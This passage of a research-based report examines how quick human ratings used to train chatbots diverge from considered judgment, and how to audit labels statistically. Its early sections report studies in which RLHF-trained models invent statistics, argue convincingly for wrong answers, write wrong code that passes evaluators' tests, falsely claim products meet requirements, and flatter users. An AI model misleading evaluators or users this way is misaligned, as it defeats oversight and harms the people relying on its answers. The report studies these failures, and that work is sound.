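Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the language model directly on preference labels. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that these methods also over-optimise, as judged by GPT-4. The curve used to describe over-optimisation in reinforcement learning fitted them well. Correcting for response length did not solve the problem and may have made it worse.

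*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) presents a theory in which the achievable improvement in a model grows roughly with √(log M), where M is the number of labeled comparisons. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles the logarithm, so the improvement grows by a factor of only √2, or about 1.4. The amount of optimization that the labels can safely support also grows only with log M, and a developer who exceeds it risks over-optimizing.

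Aouad and colleagues tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The √(log M) curve fitted the best gold scores closely, though a plain logarithm fitted almost as well in some tests. The same slow growth appeared when random noise changed 33.6% of the labels, though the curve fitted slightly less well. So collecting more labels helps even when a third of them are wrong, as long as the errors are random and the rest reflect the right standard. Aouad and colleagues leave a test with human preferences to future work.

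### Wrong answers that look right in three minutes

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had people evaluate the effects of training. In the first task, the model answered questions about long passages by choosing between two answers and arguing for one. Evaluators had three minutes to decide whether the model had chosen correctly. Reading the whole passage at 240 words a minute would have taken about 15 minutes, so they had to rely heavily on the model's argument. Three to five people with no time limit had established the correct answers. The study therefore compared quick judgments with slower ones made by other people, though the questions tested reading comprehension, not ethics.

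In the second task, programming, evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked. In all, 35 experienced readers and 10 computing students judged answers to 250 questions per task, without knowing whether each answer came from a model before or after RLHF.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong answers approved, before → after |
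|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained on judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, reward model trained on votes from a public chatbot-comparison site | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, reward for passing two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After training, people approved of the models' answers more often, but hardly any more of the answers were correct. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so training had made its wrong answers more persuasive. Evaluators put at least as much effort into checking the trained model. They used the full three minutes for both models on the reading task, and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds, compared with 540).

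The trained models learned to argue more consistently for wrong answers and to invent more convincing evidence, such as made-up statistics. Before training, a model might start by defending one answer and end by defending the other, which evaluators noticed. The trained models also wrote programs that were harder to read, and their wrong programs more often passed the few tests that evaluators wrote themselves.

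Approval of wrong answers rose as much with the first reward model in the table as with any other, even though the people whose judgments trained it had no time limit. A reward model can learn from careful judgments what a sound argument looks like without learning to check the argument, and training then rewards arguments that only look sound. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded a model for being correct, it became more accurate and its wrong answers misled people far less often, but developers have no such reward for moral advice.

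### Ratings before and after the consequences

People may also rate advice highly because they don't yet know how it will turn out. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied this with shopping advice, which has clearer right answers than moral advice. Customers had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, but could not see which products met it and had to ask a chatbot. The researchers trained one version of the chatbot on ratings given straight after the conversation and another on ratings given after a simulation of what happened next, a method they call reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. A large language model played the customers during training, so neither version learned from human ratings.

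The researchers then recruited 200 people. Each person asked one of the two chatbots about a purchase, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. After that, buyers learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers could return the product.

| Chatbot trained on | Rating before the outcome | Rating after the outcome | Regret rate | True benefit |
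|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% | −0.16 |
| Ratings after simulated outcomes | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% | 0.43 |

The true benefit was −1 for a product that failed the requirement, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for a suitable product at the lowest price. The two chatbots received practically equal immediate ratings, so a developer who collected only these ratings would have had no reason to prefer the honest one. Immediate ratings of the chatbot trained on them also did not correlate significantly with how well customers did. In one example, this chatbot claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when none did.

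Liang and colleagues explain that an immediate rating depends on how the customer expects the purchase to turn out, so the chatbot can raise the rating by making the customer too optimistic. A simulated outcome doesn't depend on what the chatbot told the customer, so exaggerating no longer raises the rating. In their analysis, even an inaccurate simulation removes the incentive to exaggerate.

Participants changed their ratings because they learned a fact, not because they thought for longer. This makes the method promising for moral advice that depends on a prediction, such as whether a frank conversation will persuade a father to stop driving. But learning the outcome can mislead people. A man who follows advice to confess a debt to his sister may regret it when she stops speaking to him. A system trained on his regret would learn to advise against confessing, even if he still believes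 on reflection that he was right to tell her.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Over two days in late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model was noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning it agreed with users and flattered them too much. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the Sunday after the release and began restoring the previous version the next day.

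The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI said that this signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. The update also altered how the model used memory and recent data, among other changes, and each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. In OpenAI's early assessment, the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company published no figures showing how much the thumbs data contributed.

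User approval also influenced the decision to release the model. OpenAI had given it to a small group of users and compared their thumbs ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users. The group seemed to like it. Automated behaviour tests looked good too, but none measured sycophancy. Some expert testers, who spend much longer with each new model, said it felt slightly off. OpenAI followed the users' response and later called this the wrong decision. A bias towards agreeable answers would have raised the model's ratings in both training and testing, so the user tests were unlikely to expose it.

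OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from the week of the rollback, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". OpenAI promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. That would help more with advice that users come to regret than with flattery they go on enjoying, since a person can be satisfied for years with an adviser who never contradicts them.

### How people rate flattering moral advice

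Later experiments tested the link between flattery and ratings directly. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) first examined eleven AI models and found that they endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. Some of the test questions came from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. When the forum had judged that the poster was in the wrong, the models disagreed 51% of the time.

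The team then ran two experiments on moral judgment. In one, 804 participants imagined themselves in such a quarrel and read either a flattering AI response or one that agreed with the forum's verdict. In the other, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a flattering or an unflattering chatbot over eight rounds.

People who got the flattering version rated themselves as more in the right on a seven-point scale, by about 2 points in the imagined quarrels and 1 point in the real ones. They were also less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship, by 1.45 and 0.49 points respectively, possibly because the flattering responses mentioned the other person and that person's point of view less often. Yet people rated the quality of the flattering responses 9% higher in both experiments.

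A reward model trained on these quality ratings would learn to take the user's side. It is harder to tell whether it would depart from the participants' considered judgments, because nobody asked them to reconsider. The forum's verdict isn't a considered judgment either, because it is a popular vote by strangers who heard one side of the story. The experiments also had no group without AI advice, so the unflattering chatbot may have made people more apologetic than they would otherwise have been. If it did, flattery explains only part of the difference between the groups.

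A much broader experiment did include such a group. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 people a selection from thirty decision tasks, including sharing money with others and contributing to a common fund. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either talked to a chatbot or didn't, and made their choice. The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, in that it was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the participant's leaning. Even so, talking to it brought the choices of people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together. The effect was no different for moral tasks. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82% had predicted that the chatbot would drive people further apart.

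Conlon and Schwardmann think that the chatbot's useful information outweighed its flattery. A version instructed to flatter more brought people together less, but did not push them further apart than having no chat. Participants also found this version less useful and less enjoyable. These results seem to conflict with those of Cheng and colleagues, but people have more reason to want support when defending their conduct in a quarrel than when sharing money in an experiment. Cheng and colleagues also compared a flattering chatbot with one that didn't flatter, whereas Conlon and Schwardmann compared a flattering chatbot with one that flattered even more.

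Both findings could hold if people rate an AI lower for disagreeing with them but barely higher for extra praise. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) found signs of this, though it studied everyday tasks rather than moral advice. Users gave an "objective" AI an average of 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the ordinary version. Ratings for more sycophantic versions did not differ significantly from those for the ordinary one. The objective AI also made users more likely to lose confidence in their opinions, which some of them may have had good reason to do. If chatbot ratings generally work this way, training on them would discourage a model from telling people that they are wrong, but it would not produce ever more extravagant flattery.

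*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports that labels changed how people saw a flattering chatbot, but not its effect on whether they thought they were in the right or ought to apologize. If raters respond similarly, telling them to watch out for flattery could lower the score they give a flattering response without reducing its influence on their moral judgment.

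People don't necessarily tire of flattery with longer experience either. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports an experiment that assigned 1,364 people to discuss personal matters for three weeks with a flattering, neutral or challenging AI, or to use no AI at all. People generally preferred advice from friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale in the flattering group than in the neutral one. The difference appeared to come from feeling understood rather than more certain. It emerged early and lasted all three weeks, so a developer who replaced immediate ratings with ratings collected over several weeks might still reward flattery.

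## How to check quick labels against deliberated ones

A developer can have the same raters judge some responses again after careful thought, then measure how far the quick ratings differ from the deliberated ones. The deliberated ratings are themselves an imperfect measure of considered judgments.

In this made-up example, a developer has 10,400 chatbot replies to questions about family life. Raters spent about a minute on each reply and clicked "approve" or "disapprove" to say whether it was a morally acceptable way to answer. They approved of 70%. The developer can pay for 400 deliberated labels, which take twenty minutes each, or about 133 hours in total.

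### Drawing the sample

A computer should pick the 400 replies at random from those that already have a quick label. If the developer audited replies that users had complained about, it would probably find a higher error rate than the dataset really has. And if raters knew in advance which replies would be audited, they might take more care with the quick labels for those replies.

Most replies are routine, so a random sample may contain few difficult ones. The developer can guess which replies are contested from signs such as disagreement between quick raters, and perhaps long reading times, since de Langis and colleagues found that agreement was lower when reading times were longer. If a quarter of the replies are contested, a random sample of 400 would include about 100 contested replies and 300 routine ones. The developer could instead audit 200 of each.

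This oversampling gives a clearer picture of the contested replies, but it distorts the overall result unless the developer corrects for it. If deliberation changes 36% of labels on the 200 contested replies and 8% on the 200 routine ones, the audit finds 72 + 16 = 88 changes in 400, or 22%. But contested replies make up half of the audit and only a quarter of the dataset, so the developer should count each contested reply as half a reply and each routine one as one and a half. The weighted total is 36 + 24 = 60 changes in 400, so the rate for the whole dataset is 15%.

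*Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) shows that when a cheap rating stands in for an expensive one, the chance of auditing an item should be proportional, up to a limit, to the square root of the cheap rating's expected squared error. For approve-or-disapprove labels, this error is the probability that deliberation changes the label. That probability is 0.36 for contested replies and 0.08 for routine ones. The square roots are 0.6 and 0.28, so the developer should audit contested replies about twice as often as routine ones.

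A developer doesn't know these probabilities before the audit. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) addresses the same problem for labels from language models. Its method starts with a purely random batch of human labels, uses them to predict where the models' labels are wrong, and then samples more heavily there, while keeping every item's chance of selection above zero. If the developer never audited replies that looked routine, no weighting could reveal the mistakes among them.

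The rest of the example uses a simple random sample of 400 replies, so every reply counts equally.

### Fixing the procedure and hiding the first label

The developer should write down the deliberation procedure before anyone starts. Raters might read the whole reply, check its factual claims, consider how it could affect each person involved, look for the best argument against their first inclination, and discuss the reply with other raters. Otherwise, an auditor could keep raising objections to a quick approval he suspects is wrong until the rater gives in, but accept approvals he agrees with after two minutes.

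The plan should also say what happens when a rater can't decide. *PairPref* (2026), a test of when a chatbot should use what it remembers about someone's preferences, let annotators mark an item as uncertain, and had a separate option for saying that none of the candidate replies was acceptable. A forced choice would have merged these two answers. In the example, every rater reaches a decision, which keeps the arithmetic simple.

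The same person should give both labels, because otherwise the audit also measures differences between people. She shouldn't see her first label while deliberating. If she does, she may repeat it to look consistent, or change it because being asked again suggests that she got it wrong. The annotators who checked *PairPref* saw neither the original labels nor any automated judgments, and they received the items in random order. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten people repeated their comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier choices.

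A rater can still remember her quick label when it is hidden from her. Waiting two weeks before asking her to deliberate helps, but her standards may drift in the meantime, and some of her answers would change even if she answered quickly again.

### Separating second thoughts from ordinary instability

To measure these other changes, the developer can have the same raters *quickly* re-rate another 200 randomly chosen replies after the same two-week gap. Suppose 14 of these labels (7%) change, seven in each direction. That is somewhat below the rate for controversial choices in the kidney study.

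A second quick rating of the 400 audited replies would have changed about 28 labels. 60 labels changed in the audit, so nearly half of those changes might have happened without any deliberation. A developer who skipped the repeats would attribute all 60 to careful thought. With only 200 repeats, though, the estimate is rough, and the true rate of quick reversals could be from about 3.5% to 10.5%, or 14 to 42 changes in 400.

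Some replies should also get two deliberated labels. If raters reverse their deliberated labels as often as their quick ones, the deliberation procedure may be too weak, or the replies may raise questions that reflection doesn't settle. In either case, when a quick label and a deliberated label differ, the developer shouldn't assume the deliberated one is correct.

### Agreement, kappa and direction

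| | Approve after deliberation | Disapprove after deliberation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve quickly | 234 | 46 | 280 |
| Disapprove quickly | 14 | 106 | 120 |
| Total | 248 | 152 | 400 |

The quick and deliberated labels match on 234 + 106 = 340 replies, so agreement is 85%. But some matches would occur by chance. A person who approved every reply without reading it would match the deliberated labels 62% of the time.

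*Cohen's kappa* allows for this. Raters approve of 70% of replies quickly and 62% after deliberation. If the two sets of labels were unrelated, both would be approvals 0.70 × 0.62 = 43.4% of the time and both disapprovals 0.30 × 0.38 = 11.4% of the time, giving 54.8% agreement by chance. Kappa is the share of the remaining distance that the labels cover:

kappa = (0.85 − 0.548) / (1 − 0.548) ≈ 0.67

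The 200 repeated quick ratings agree with the original quick ratings 93% of the time, which gives a kappa of about 0.83 if 70% of the labels are approvals on both occasions. So raters' quick labels match a second set of quick labels better than they match the deliberated labels.

Kappa depends heavily on how common each answer is. If raters approved of 90% of replies in both conditions, 85% agreement would give a kappa of only 0.17, because chance alone would produce 82% agreement. Kappa can't be calculated when every answer is the same, as happened in one check in *PairPref*, where both annotators marked all 400 preferences as still valid. A developer should therefore publish the full table of counts along with kappa.

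Neither agreement nor kappa shows whether deliberation pushes labels in one direction. Of the 60 labels that changed, 46 went from approval to disapproval and 14 the other way. *McNemar's test*, which *TRIAGE*, a guide to evaluating medical AI, describes as suited to before-and-after comparisons, uses only the cases that changed:

χ² = (46 − 14)² / (46 + 14) = 1,024 / 60 ≈ 17.1

If deliberation were equally likely to change a rating in either direction, the 60 changes would behave like 60 coin tosses, and a value this large would occur less than once in 10,000 audits. Ordinary instability in the ratings doesn't produce a false alarm, because two quick ratings of the same reply under the same conditions are interchangeable. Changes from approval to disapproval are therefore as likely as changes from disapproval to approval, even though approvals are more common.

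Comparing only the reversal rates would hide most of the drop in approval after deliberation. Raters reversed 16% of their quick approvals and 12% of their quick disapprovals. Because they had given far more quick approvals than disapprovals, overall approval fell by 8 points, with a 95% margin of error of about 3.7 points.

McNemar's test is less accurate when few labels change, as might happen in an audit of a single topic. When there are fewer than 20 changes, *Large-scale online semantic indexing of biomedical articles* uses a version called mid-p, which is based on exact coin-toss probabilities. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) compared several versions and found that mid-p performed well. No version detects changes that cancel out, such as 30 in each direction.

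### Correcting the average

The audit also lets the developer estimate what share of all its replies raters would approve of after deliberation. The audited replies alone give an estimate of 62%, but the other 10,000 quick labels also contain useful information. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method of the same name that combines a small set of trusted labels with a large set of easily obtained predictions from machine-learning systems. Its formula for averages comes from survey statistics, where it is called the difference estimator. Quick human ratings can take the place of the machine predictions.

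The method starts with the average of the cheap labels and subtracts their average error, measured in the audit:

estimate = (average quick label in the other 10,000) − (average of quick minus deliberated in the audit)

With approval counted as 1 and disapproval as 0, the corrected estimate is 0.70 − (0.70 − 0.62) = 0.62, or 62%. This equals the audit's own figure only because the audited replies had the same quick approval rate as the rest. Suppose the random draw had happened to include some easier replies, and raters approved 72% quickly and 64% after deliberation. The audit alone would give 64%, but the corrected estimate would still be 0.70 − (0.72 − 0.64) = 0.62, or 62%.

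The 95% margin of error has two parts:

± 1.96 × √[Var(quick − deliberated) / 400 + Var(quick) / 10,000]

In the audit, the quick label minus the deliberated label is 1 for 46 replies, −1 for 14 and 0 for the rest, so the variance of the difference is 0.15 − 0.08² = 0.1436. The variance of the quick labels is 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.21. The margin of error using both sets of labels is therefore 3.8 percentage points. With the 400 deliberated labels alone, it is 1.96 × √(0.62 × 0.38 / 400), or 4.8 points. The developer would need about 620 deliberated labels to reach 3.8 points without the quick ones, so the method saves around 73 hours of deliberation.

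The saving depends on how closely the two kinds of label are related. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for when the basic method gives a more precise estimate than the audited labels alone. When the audit covers a small part of the data and labels are yes or no, the deliberated approval rate must be more than 50 percentage points higher among replies that raters quickly approved than among those they quickly disapproved. Here the rates are 84% and 12%, a difference of 72 points. On contested replies alone, the difference might well be under 50 points, and adding the quick labels would then make the estimate less precise.

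*PPI++* (2023) avoids this problem by adjusting how much the estimate relies on the quick labels. If the quick labels are uninformative, the estimate relies on the audited ones alone. In the example, this version would reduce the margin slightly further, to about 3.5 points.

The developer can calculate how many deliberated labels an audit needs from the precision it wants. A margin of 2 points would take about 1,730 deliberated labels if the developer also uses the quick labels, and about 2,260 if it doesn't. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides formulas for such calculations and warns that researchers who count predictions as if they were trusted labels will plan samples that are too small.

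The quick labels are useful here partly because the developer already has them. If it had to buy them for the audit, *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* gives a formula for dividing the budget. When a deliberated label costs twenty times as much as a quick one and the two disagree 15% of the time, about 30% of the replies should get both. The margin of error would then be only about 7% smaller than if the developer spent the whole budget on deliberated labels.

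All these margins assume that the audited replies are a random sample. Song and colleagues show that every method, including the simple average of the trusted labels, gives biased results if an item's chance of getting a trusted label depends on what that label would be. This could happen if raters were free to skip the replies that troubled them most. Song and colleagues also warn against double-dipping, or training a prediction model on the same items later used to correct it. In their test with house prices, this made the margins of error too small. The simple formulas also treat every label as independent, so the true margin would be wider if ten raters each supplied forty deliberated labels and some were stricter than others.

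### Why a corrected average does not correct the labels

The corrected average shows that raters would approve of about 6,200 of the other 10,000 replies after deliberation, not 7,000, but it doesn't show which ones. If the audit's rates hold, raters would reverse about 1,150 of the 7,000 quick approvals and 350 of the 3,000 quick disapprovals, so about 1,500 labels would change.

Changing 800 randomly chosen approvals to disapprovals would correct the total but raise the number of mismatched labels from 1,500 to about 2,040. Raters would stand by 84% of those approvals, so the change would fix about 130 labels and spoil about 670.

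Lowering all of a reward model's scores by the same amount would have no effect, since only the gaps between scores matter. A developer can use the corrected average to decide whether a set of quick labels is good enough, or to compare two versions of a rating task. To improve the training data, the developer has to predict which labels would change with deliberation.

### Predicting slow judgments from quick ones

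In *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018) tried to predict the judgments people reach after deliberating. Like the earlier Oxford pilot, the study used numerical comparisons and political statements, so it measured factual judgments, not moral ones. Participants gave each answer as a probability. They had to make the comparisons without looking anything up, but could search the web to check the statements.

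Everyone answered each question three times. On the numerical task, participants had 15 seconds for a fast judgment, then another 60 seconds to revise it into a medium one, and another 180 seconds for a slow one. For the political statements, the three periods were 30, 90 and 360 seconds. Participants could finish early, so some "slow" judgments took less than 30 seconds. The researchers collected about 25,000 judgments from more than 800 people. Most were volunteers who wanted to improve their own judgment, because the researchers had found it hard to pay online workers in a way that encouraged effort without also encouraging them to look up answers.

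The researchers then trained algorithms to predict people's slow judgments. To imitate a developer who has only a few slow labels, they hid most of the slow judgments from the training data, leaving about 10% in one version and about 3% in another. The table gives the average squared difference between the predicted and actual slow judgments, so lower is better.

| Prediction method | Political: all | Political: 10% | Political: 3% | Numerical: all | Numerical: 10% | Numerical: 3% |
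|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always guess 50% | 0.137 | 0.137 | 0.137 | 0.138 | 0.138 | 0.138 |
| Regression on everyone's answers to the same question | 0.123 | 0.126 | 0.127 | 0.098 | 0.107 | 0.114 |
| Matrix factorization, as in film recommendations | 0.124 | 0.126 | 0.127 | 0.102 | 0.113 | 0.112 |
| Neural network | 0.130 | 0.131 | 0.129 | 0.136 | 0.136 | 0.138 |
| Assume everyone gives the correct answer with certainty | 0.242 | 0.242 | 0.242 | 0.216 | 0.216 | 0.216 |

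Hiding 97% of the slow judgments barely raised the error on the political statements, but only because the predictions were poor to begin with. An error of 0.137 means a typical miss of 37 percentage points, and 0.127 means one of 36. On the numerical task, the best method with 3% of the slow judgments cut the typical miss from 37 points to 33. Assuming that people would give the correct answers with certainty was worse than always guessing 50%, because slow judgments were often hesitant or wrong.

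Evans and colleagues concluded that their dataset was unsuitable for testing such methods. Slow judgments were more accurate than fast ones, but by less than the researchers had hoped, which left little change to predict. Differences between participants were hard to distinguish from noise. Half of the participants answered five questions or fewer, and the researchers couldn't rule out that the best two-thirds were all equally skilled. Each task also had fewer than 2,500 questions, too few for the algorithms to learn which kinds were hard. The regression, one of the two best methods, used neither the wording of the question nor the identity of the person answering.

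The study also provides limited evidence on whether a person's quick answer predicts her own slow one. To separate the training data from the test, the researchers always removed her medium judgment on the same question, and removed her fast judgment 80% of the time, so the algorithms mostly had to work from other people's answers. A developer would usually have the rater's own quick label for every reply, so its predictions might be better. People were also less likely to change fast judgments they had made with confidence, which would help the developer choose which labels to check.

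The researchers recommended choosing a task that needs more thought and research, adding practice questions, collecting more answers per person and allowing a wider range of responses. They pointed out that the method doesn't need questions with objective answers. They had also asked machine-learning researchers how useful particular papers were for their own work, but couldn't collect enough answers. Moral judgments of chatbot replies would also fit the method, and today's language models could make far more use of the replies' wording than the algorithms of 2018. The models would still need enough deliberated labels to learn from, plus a separate random set to test their predictions.

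### Does a prompt to reconfirm count as deliberation?

Asking raters "are you sure?" is a much cheaper way to get a second judgment. Park, Deng and colleagues (2026) did this in *MM-SCALE* while collecting moral ratings to test AI models that interpret images. Online workers in the United States and Britain saw a computer-generated picture of a situation and rated, from 1 to 5, how morally acceptable various actions in it would be. An AI model also rated each action. If its rating differed from the worker's by at least one point, the software asked the worker to reconfirm the rating and to check whether it was based on the picture, the text or both.

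Workers received this request for 5,284 of the 21,977 actions (24%) and changed their rating in 366 cases (6.9% of the requests). These were real moral judgments, but they were about actions in pictures, not AI output.

The prompt only required workers to look at their ratings again, so the 93% figure doesn't show how many quick moral ratings would survive deliberation. Workers didn't have to spend a minimum time, find out anything new or consider an opposing argument. They also still remembered their old rating clearly, and confirming it was the quickest way to continue. The pop-up in the kidney study prompted very few corrections, even from people who answered differently when a controversial pair came up again. A prompt to reconfirm catches slips and perhaps some doubts that a worker already had.

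The 6.9% doesn't apply to the whole dataset either, because the software only queried ratings that differed from the model's. A worker whose hasty rating matched the model's received no request. Some workers who received one may have changed their rating because they took the request as a sign that it was wrong. To distinguish these changes from real second thoughts, the software would also have to query some ratings at random.

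Park and colleagues found that removing the reconfirmed ratings barely changed the models' overall ranking scores (by less than 0.01). But they didn't repeat the process with a different AI model, and they acknowledge that the model they used may have influenced which new scenarios workers proposed.

### The same label for different reasons

An audit that compares only labels counts the 340 unchanged ones as successes. But a rater can give the same label twice for different reasons. Suppose a reply coldly tells a mother how to read her teenage son's messages in secret. A rater disapproves after a minute because of the tone, and after twenty minutes because of the son's privacy. If the chatbot later gives the same advice warmly, the rater's quick label may change to approval while her deliberated label stays the same.

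*Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) measured how often people and AI models give different reasons for the same moral label. It did not compare quick judgments with slow ones. Three annotators from a pool of five judged each of 500 items adapted from ETHICS, a set of moral test questions, and seven AI models judged the same items. For three of the five types of question, the annotators and models also chose reasons from a fixed list, such as harm, honesty or promise-keeping.

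The three leading models matched the annotators' majority label on 88% to 89% of items, with a kappa of about 0.85. Their reasons matched the annotators' reasons much less well. In one type of question, someone gives an excuse for not doing what they should, and the annotator decides whether it is reasonable. One excuse for not paying at a toll booth was "No because I stole this car." All the annotators and models rejected it. Two of the three annotators said the theft was irrelevant to the duty to pay, while every model chose "morally wrong" as the main reason. Across all items of this type, annotators chose "irrelevant" most often, at 38%, while the leading models chose "morally wrong" 57% of the time.

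Some of this difference is ordinary disagreement, because people also often choose different reasons from one another. For everyday moral questions, the researchers measured overlap by dividing the number of reasons two judges shared by the number chosen by at least one of them. If one judge picks harm and honesty and the other picks harm and respect, the overlap is one-third. The average overlap was 0.42 between two annotators and 0.35 between an annotator and a model. For the moral principles behind judgments of excuses, it was 0.27 between two annotators and 0.24 between an annotator and a model. The models therefore differ from people only somewhat more than people differ from one another. The human figures come from five annotators with a similar Central European background. For an audit, it matters more that two people can agree on most labels while choosing largely different reasons.

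A developer can ask raters for their reasons, but only after they give the label, because experiments by Ng and colleagues suggest that thinking about reasons first could change it. Even then, a rater may give a reason she thought of afterwards to defend her label. Machidon and colleagues likewise do not treat a model's stated reasons as evidence of what caused its answer.

The developer could get more direct evidence by rewriting some of the audited replies so that only the tone or only the advice changes, then collecting quick and deliberated labels for each version. If raters quickly approve of the rewritten reply to the mother but still disapprove after twenty minutes, the quick and deliberated labels for the original reply matched partly by luck. The developer would then know that its quick labels are least reliable for bad advice that sounds kind, and could use more of its deliberated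 labels on such replies.

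## Ways to collect slower judgments

One way to get a deliberated label is to give a rater twenty minutes alone with a reply. Other procedures range from adding a few clicks after each choice to holding a long weekend of discussion, and some ask people for general principles instead of ratings. Few of the studies that used these other procedures checked whether people's slower answers differed from their quick ones.

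### Correcting what a model inferred

A rater who prefers a frank conversation to disabling her father's car may care about honesty, her father's dignity or avoiding an argument. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) let people see and correct a model's estimate of such reasons. A language model first wrote reasons for choosing each option in everyday moral dilemmas, then condensed them into ten dimensions, such as moral integrity, social harmony and privacy.

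In the experiment, 450 online participants each made twenty choices about which of two actions was "more ethical or understandable". One group only chose. The other two also saw three inferences after each choice. People in one of these groups could keep or remove each inference, and people in the other could change its strength on a five-level scale. The researchers then fitted one weight per dimension for each person by minimizing:

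error in predicting the choices + (λ/2)·‖θ‖² + (μ/2)·‖θ − θ̄‖²

Here θ is the person's set of weights and θ̄ is the set that her edits imply. The constant λ keeps the weights small, and μ sets how strongly the edits affect them. If μ is zero, the model learns from the choices alone.

Using the ten named dimensions instead of ten random ones improved predictions of a participant's other choices by 8.1 percentage points. Letting people edit the inferences added another 4.5 points when they could keep or remove them, and 2.3 points when they could change their strength. The method is also cheap, at $3.75 a session, or about 19 cents a choice. The median session took 14 minutes.

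But the researchers tested the predictions on other quick choices from the same session. If someone thought carefully before correcting an inference and then contradicted the correction in her next quick choice, the test would count the correction as a mistake. The gains therefore show that edits help predict quick choices, but not whether they bring the model closer to considered judgments. People's approval of the result isn't a reliable guide either. In a parallel study of films, participants who could keep or remove inferences preferred the summaries that used their edits, although the edits did not improve predictions.

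The language model also limited which reasons participants could record. They could accept, drop or rescale its ten dimensions but could not add their own.

### Written reasons

A text box lets raters give any reason they like, but it costs more. *Evaluating the Rationale Understanding of Critical Reasoning in Logical Reading Comprehension* (2023) describes paying workers $2 a question for an estimated seven to ten minutes of writing, plus 30 cents for someone else to check each explanation. At those rates, one checked explanation for each of 10,000 chatbot replies would cost $23,000.

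Asking raters to explain each judgment would give developers a record of changes that labels miss. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) reports a study in which the same five annotators judged statements against a text and then against a picture, and explained their answers each time. The researchers examined 170 items on which the pattern of disagreement had changed. Among cases where an annotator kept the same label and the researchers could classify the reason, the reason stayed the same in 234 and changed in 157, or 40%. The task was not a moral one, and the annotators were responding to new evidence, so this rate won't apply to someone who rereads the same chatbot reply.

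Raters can fill in a written justification without thinking carefully about their judgment. When workers had to justify their ratings of factual claims about COVID-19, 48% of them used only text copied from web pages, according to *Can the Crowd Judge Truthfulness?* (2021). Raters can now use a chatbot to produce new text just as easily.

Ng and colleagues found that thinking about reasons can change a moral answer. A developer could therefore collect a quick label, then the rater's reasons, then a second label. The second label would add only seconds and would show whether writing out the reasons had changed the rater's mind.

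### Reflexive annotating

In *Label from Somewhere*, Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026) asked raters to explain how their own background shaped their judgments, a practice called *reflexive annotating*. Thirty crowd workers listed their ethnicity, gender and ability, and noted how each had helped or hindered them in life. They then rated the fairness of two short advertisements, one for a secretarial job and one for a beauty product. Afterward, they highlighted passages that seemed fair or unfair, tagged them with parts of their identity and explained the connection. The workers were making moral judgments, but about advertisements rather than a chatbot's answers.

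Participants took 32 minutes on average and were paid £9 an hour, or about £2.40 per text. The developer gets each rating with an account of where it came from, which could help explain why raters disagree. One participant objected to a beauty advertisement and linked her objection to the way it ranked skin colours. Another said the same advertisement made her feel good because she was unhappy with her skin.

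Some people also had second thoughts. One woman rated the job advertisement "very fair", then noticed that its demand for native English speakers could exclude fluent bilingual people. The procedure did not include a second rating, so a model trained on the scores would still learn that the advertisement was very fair.

Arzberger and colleagues had no comparison group. Participants had also just spent time thinking about how gender and ethnicity affect people's lives, so even their first ratings weren't ordinary quick ratings. This may have helped them notice discrimination, or led them to look for it at the expense of other concerns. One participant criticized a beauty advertisement for excluding people on low incomes but tagged the passage "gender".

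The reflection was also hard on some participants. A few described painful memories or guilt about their advantages, and others withdrew into one-word answers. Detailed accounts of people's identities create a privacy risk, since a few facts together may identify someone. The researchers suggest saving the method for high-stakes or morally complex cases.

### Ratings after people have acted

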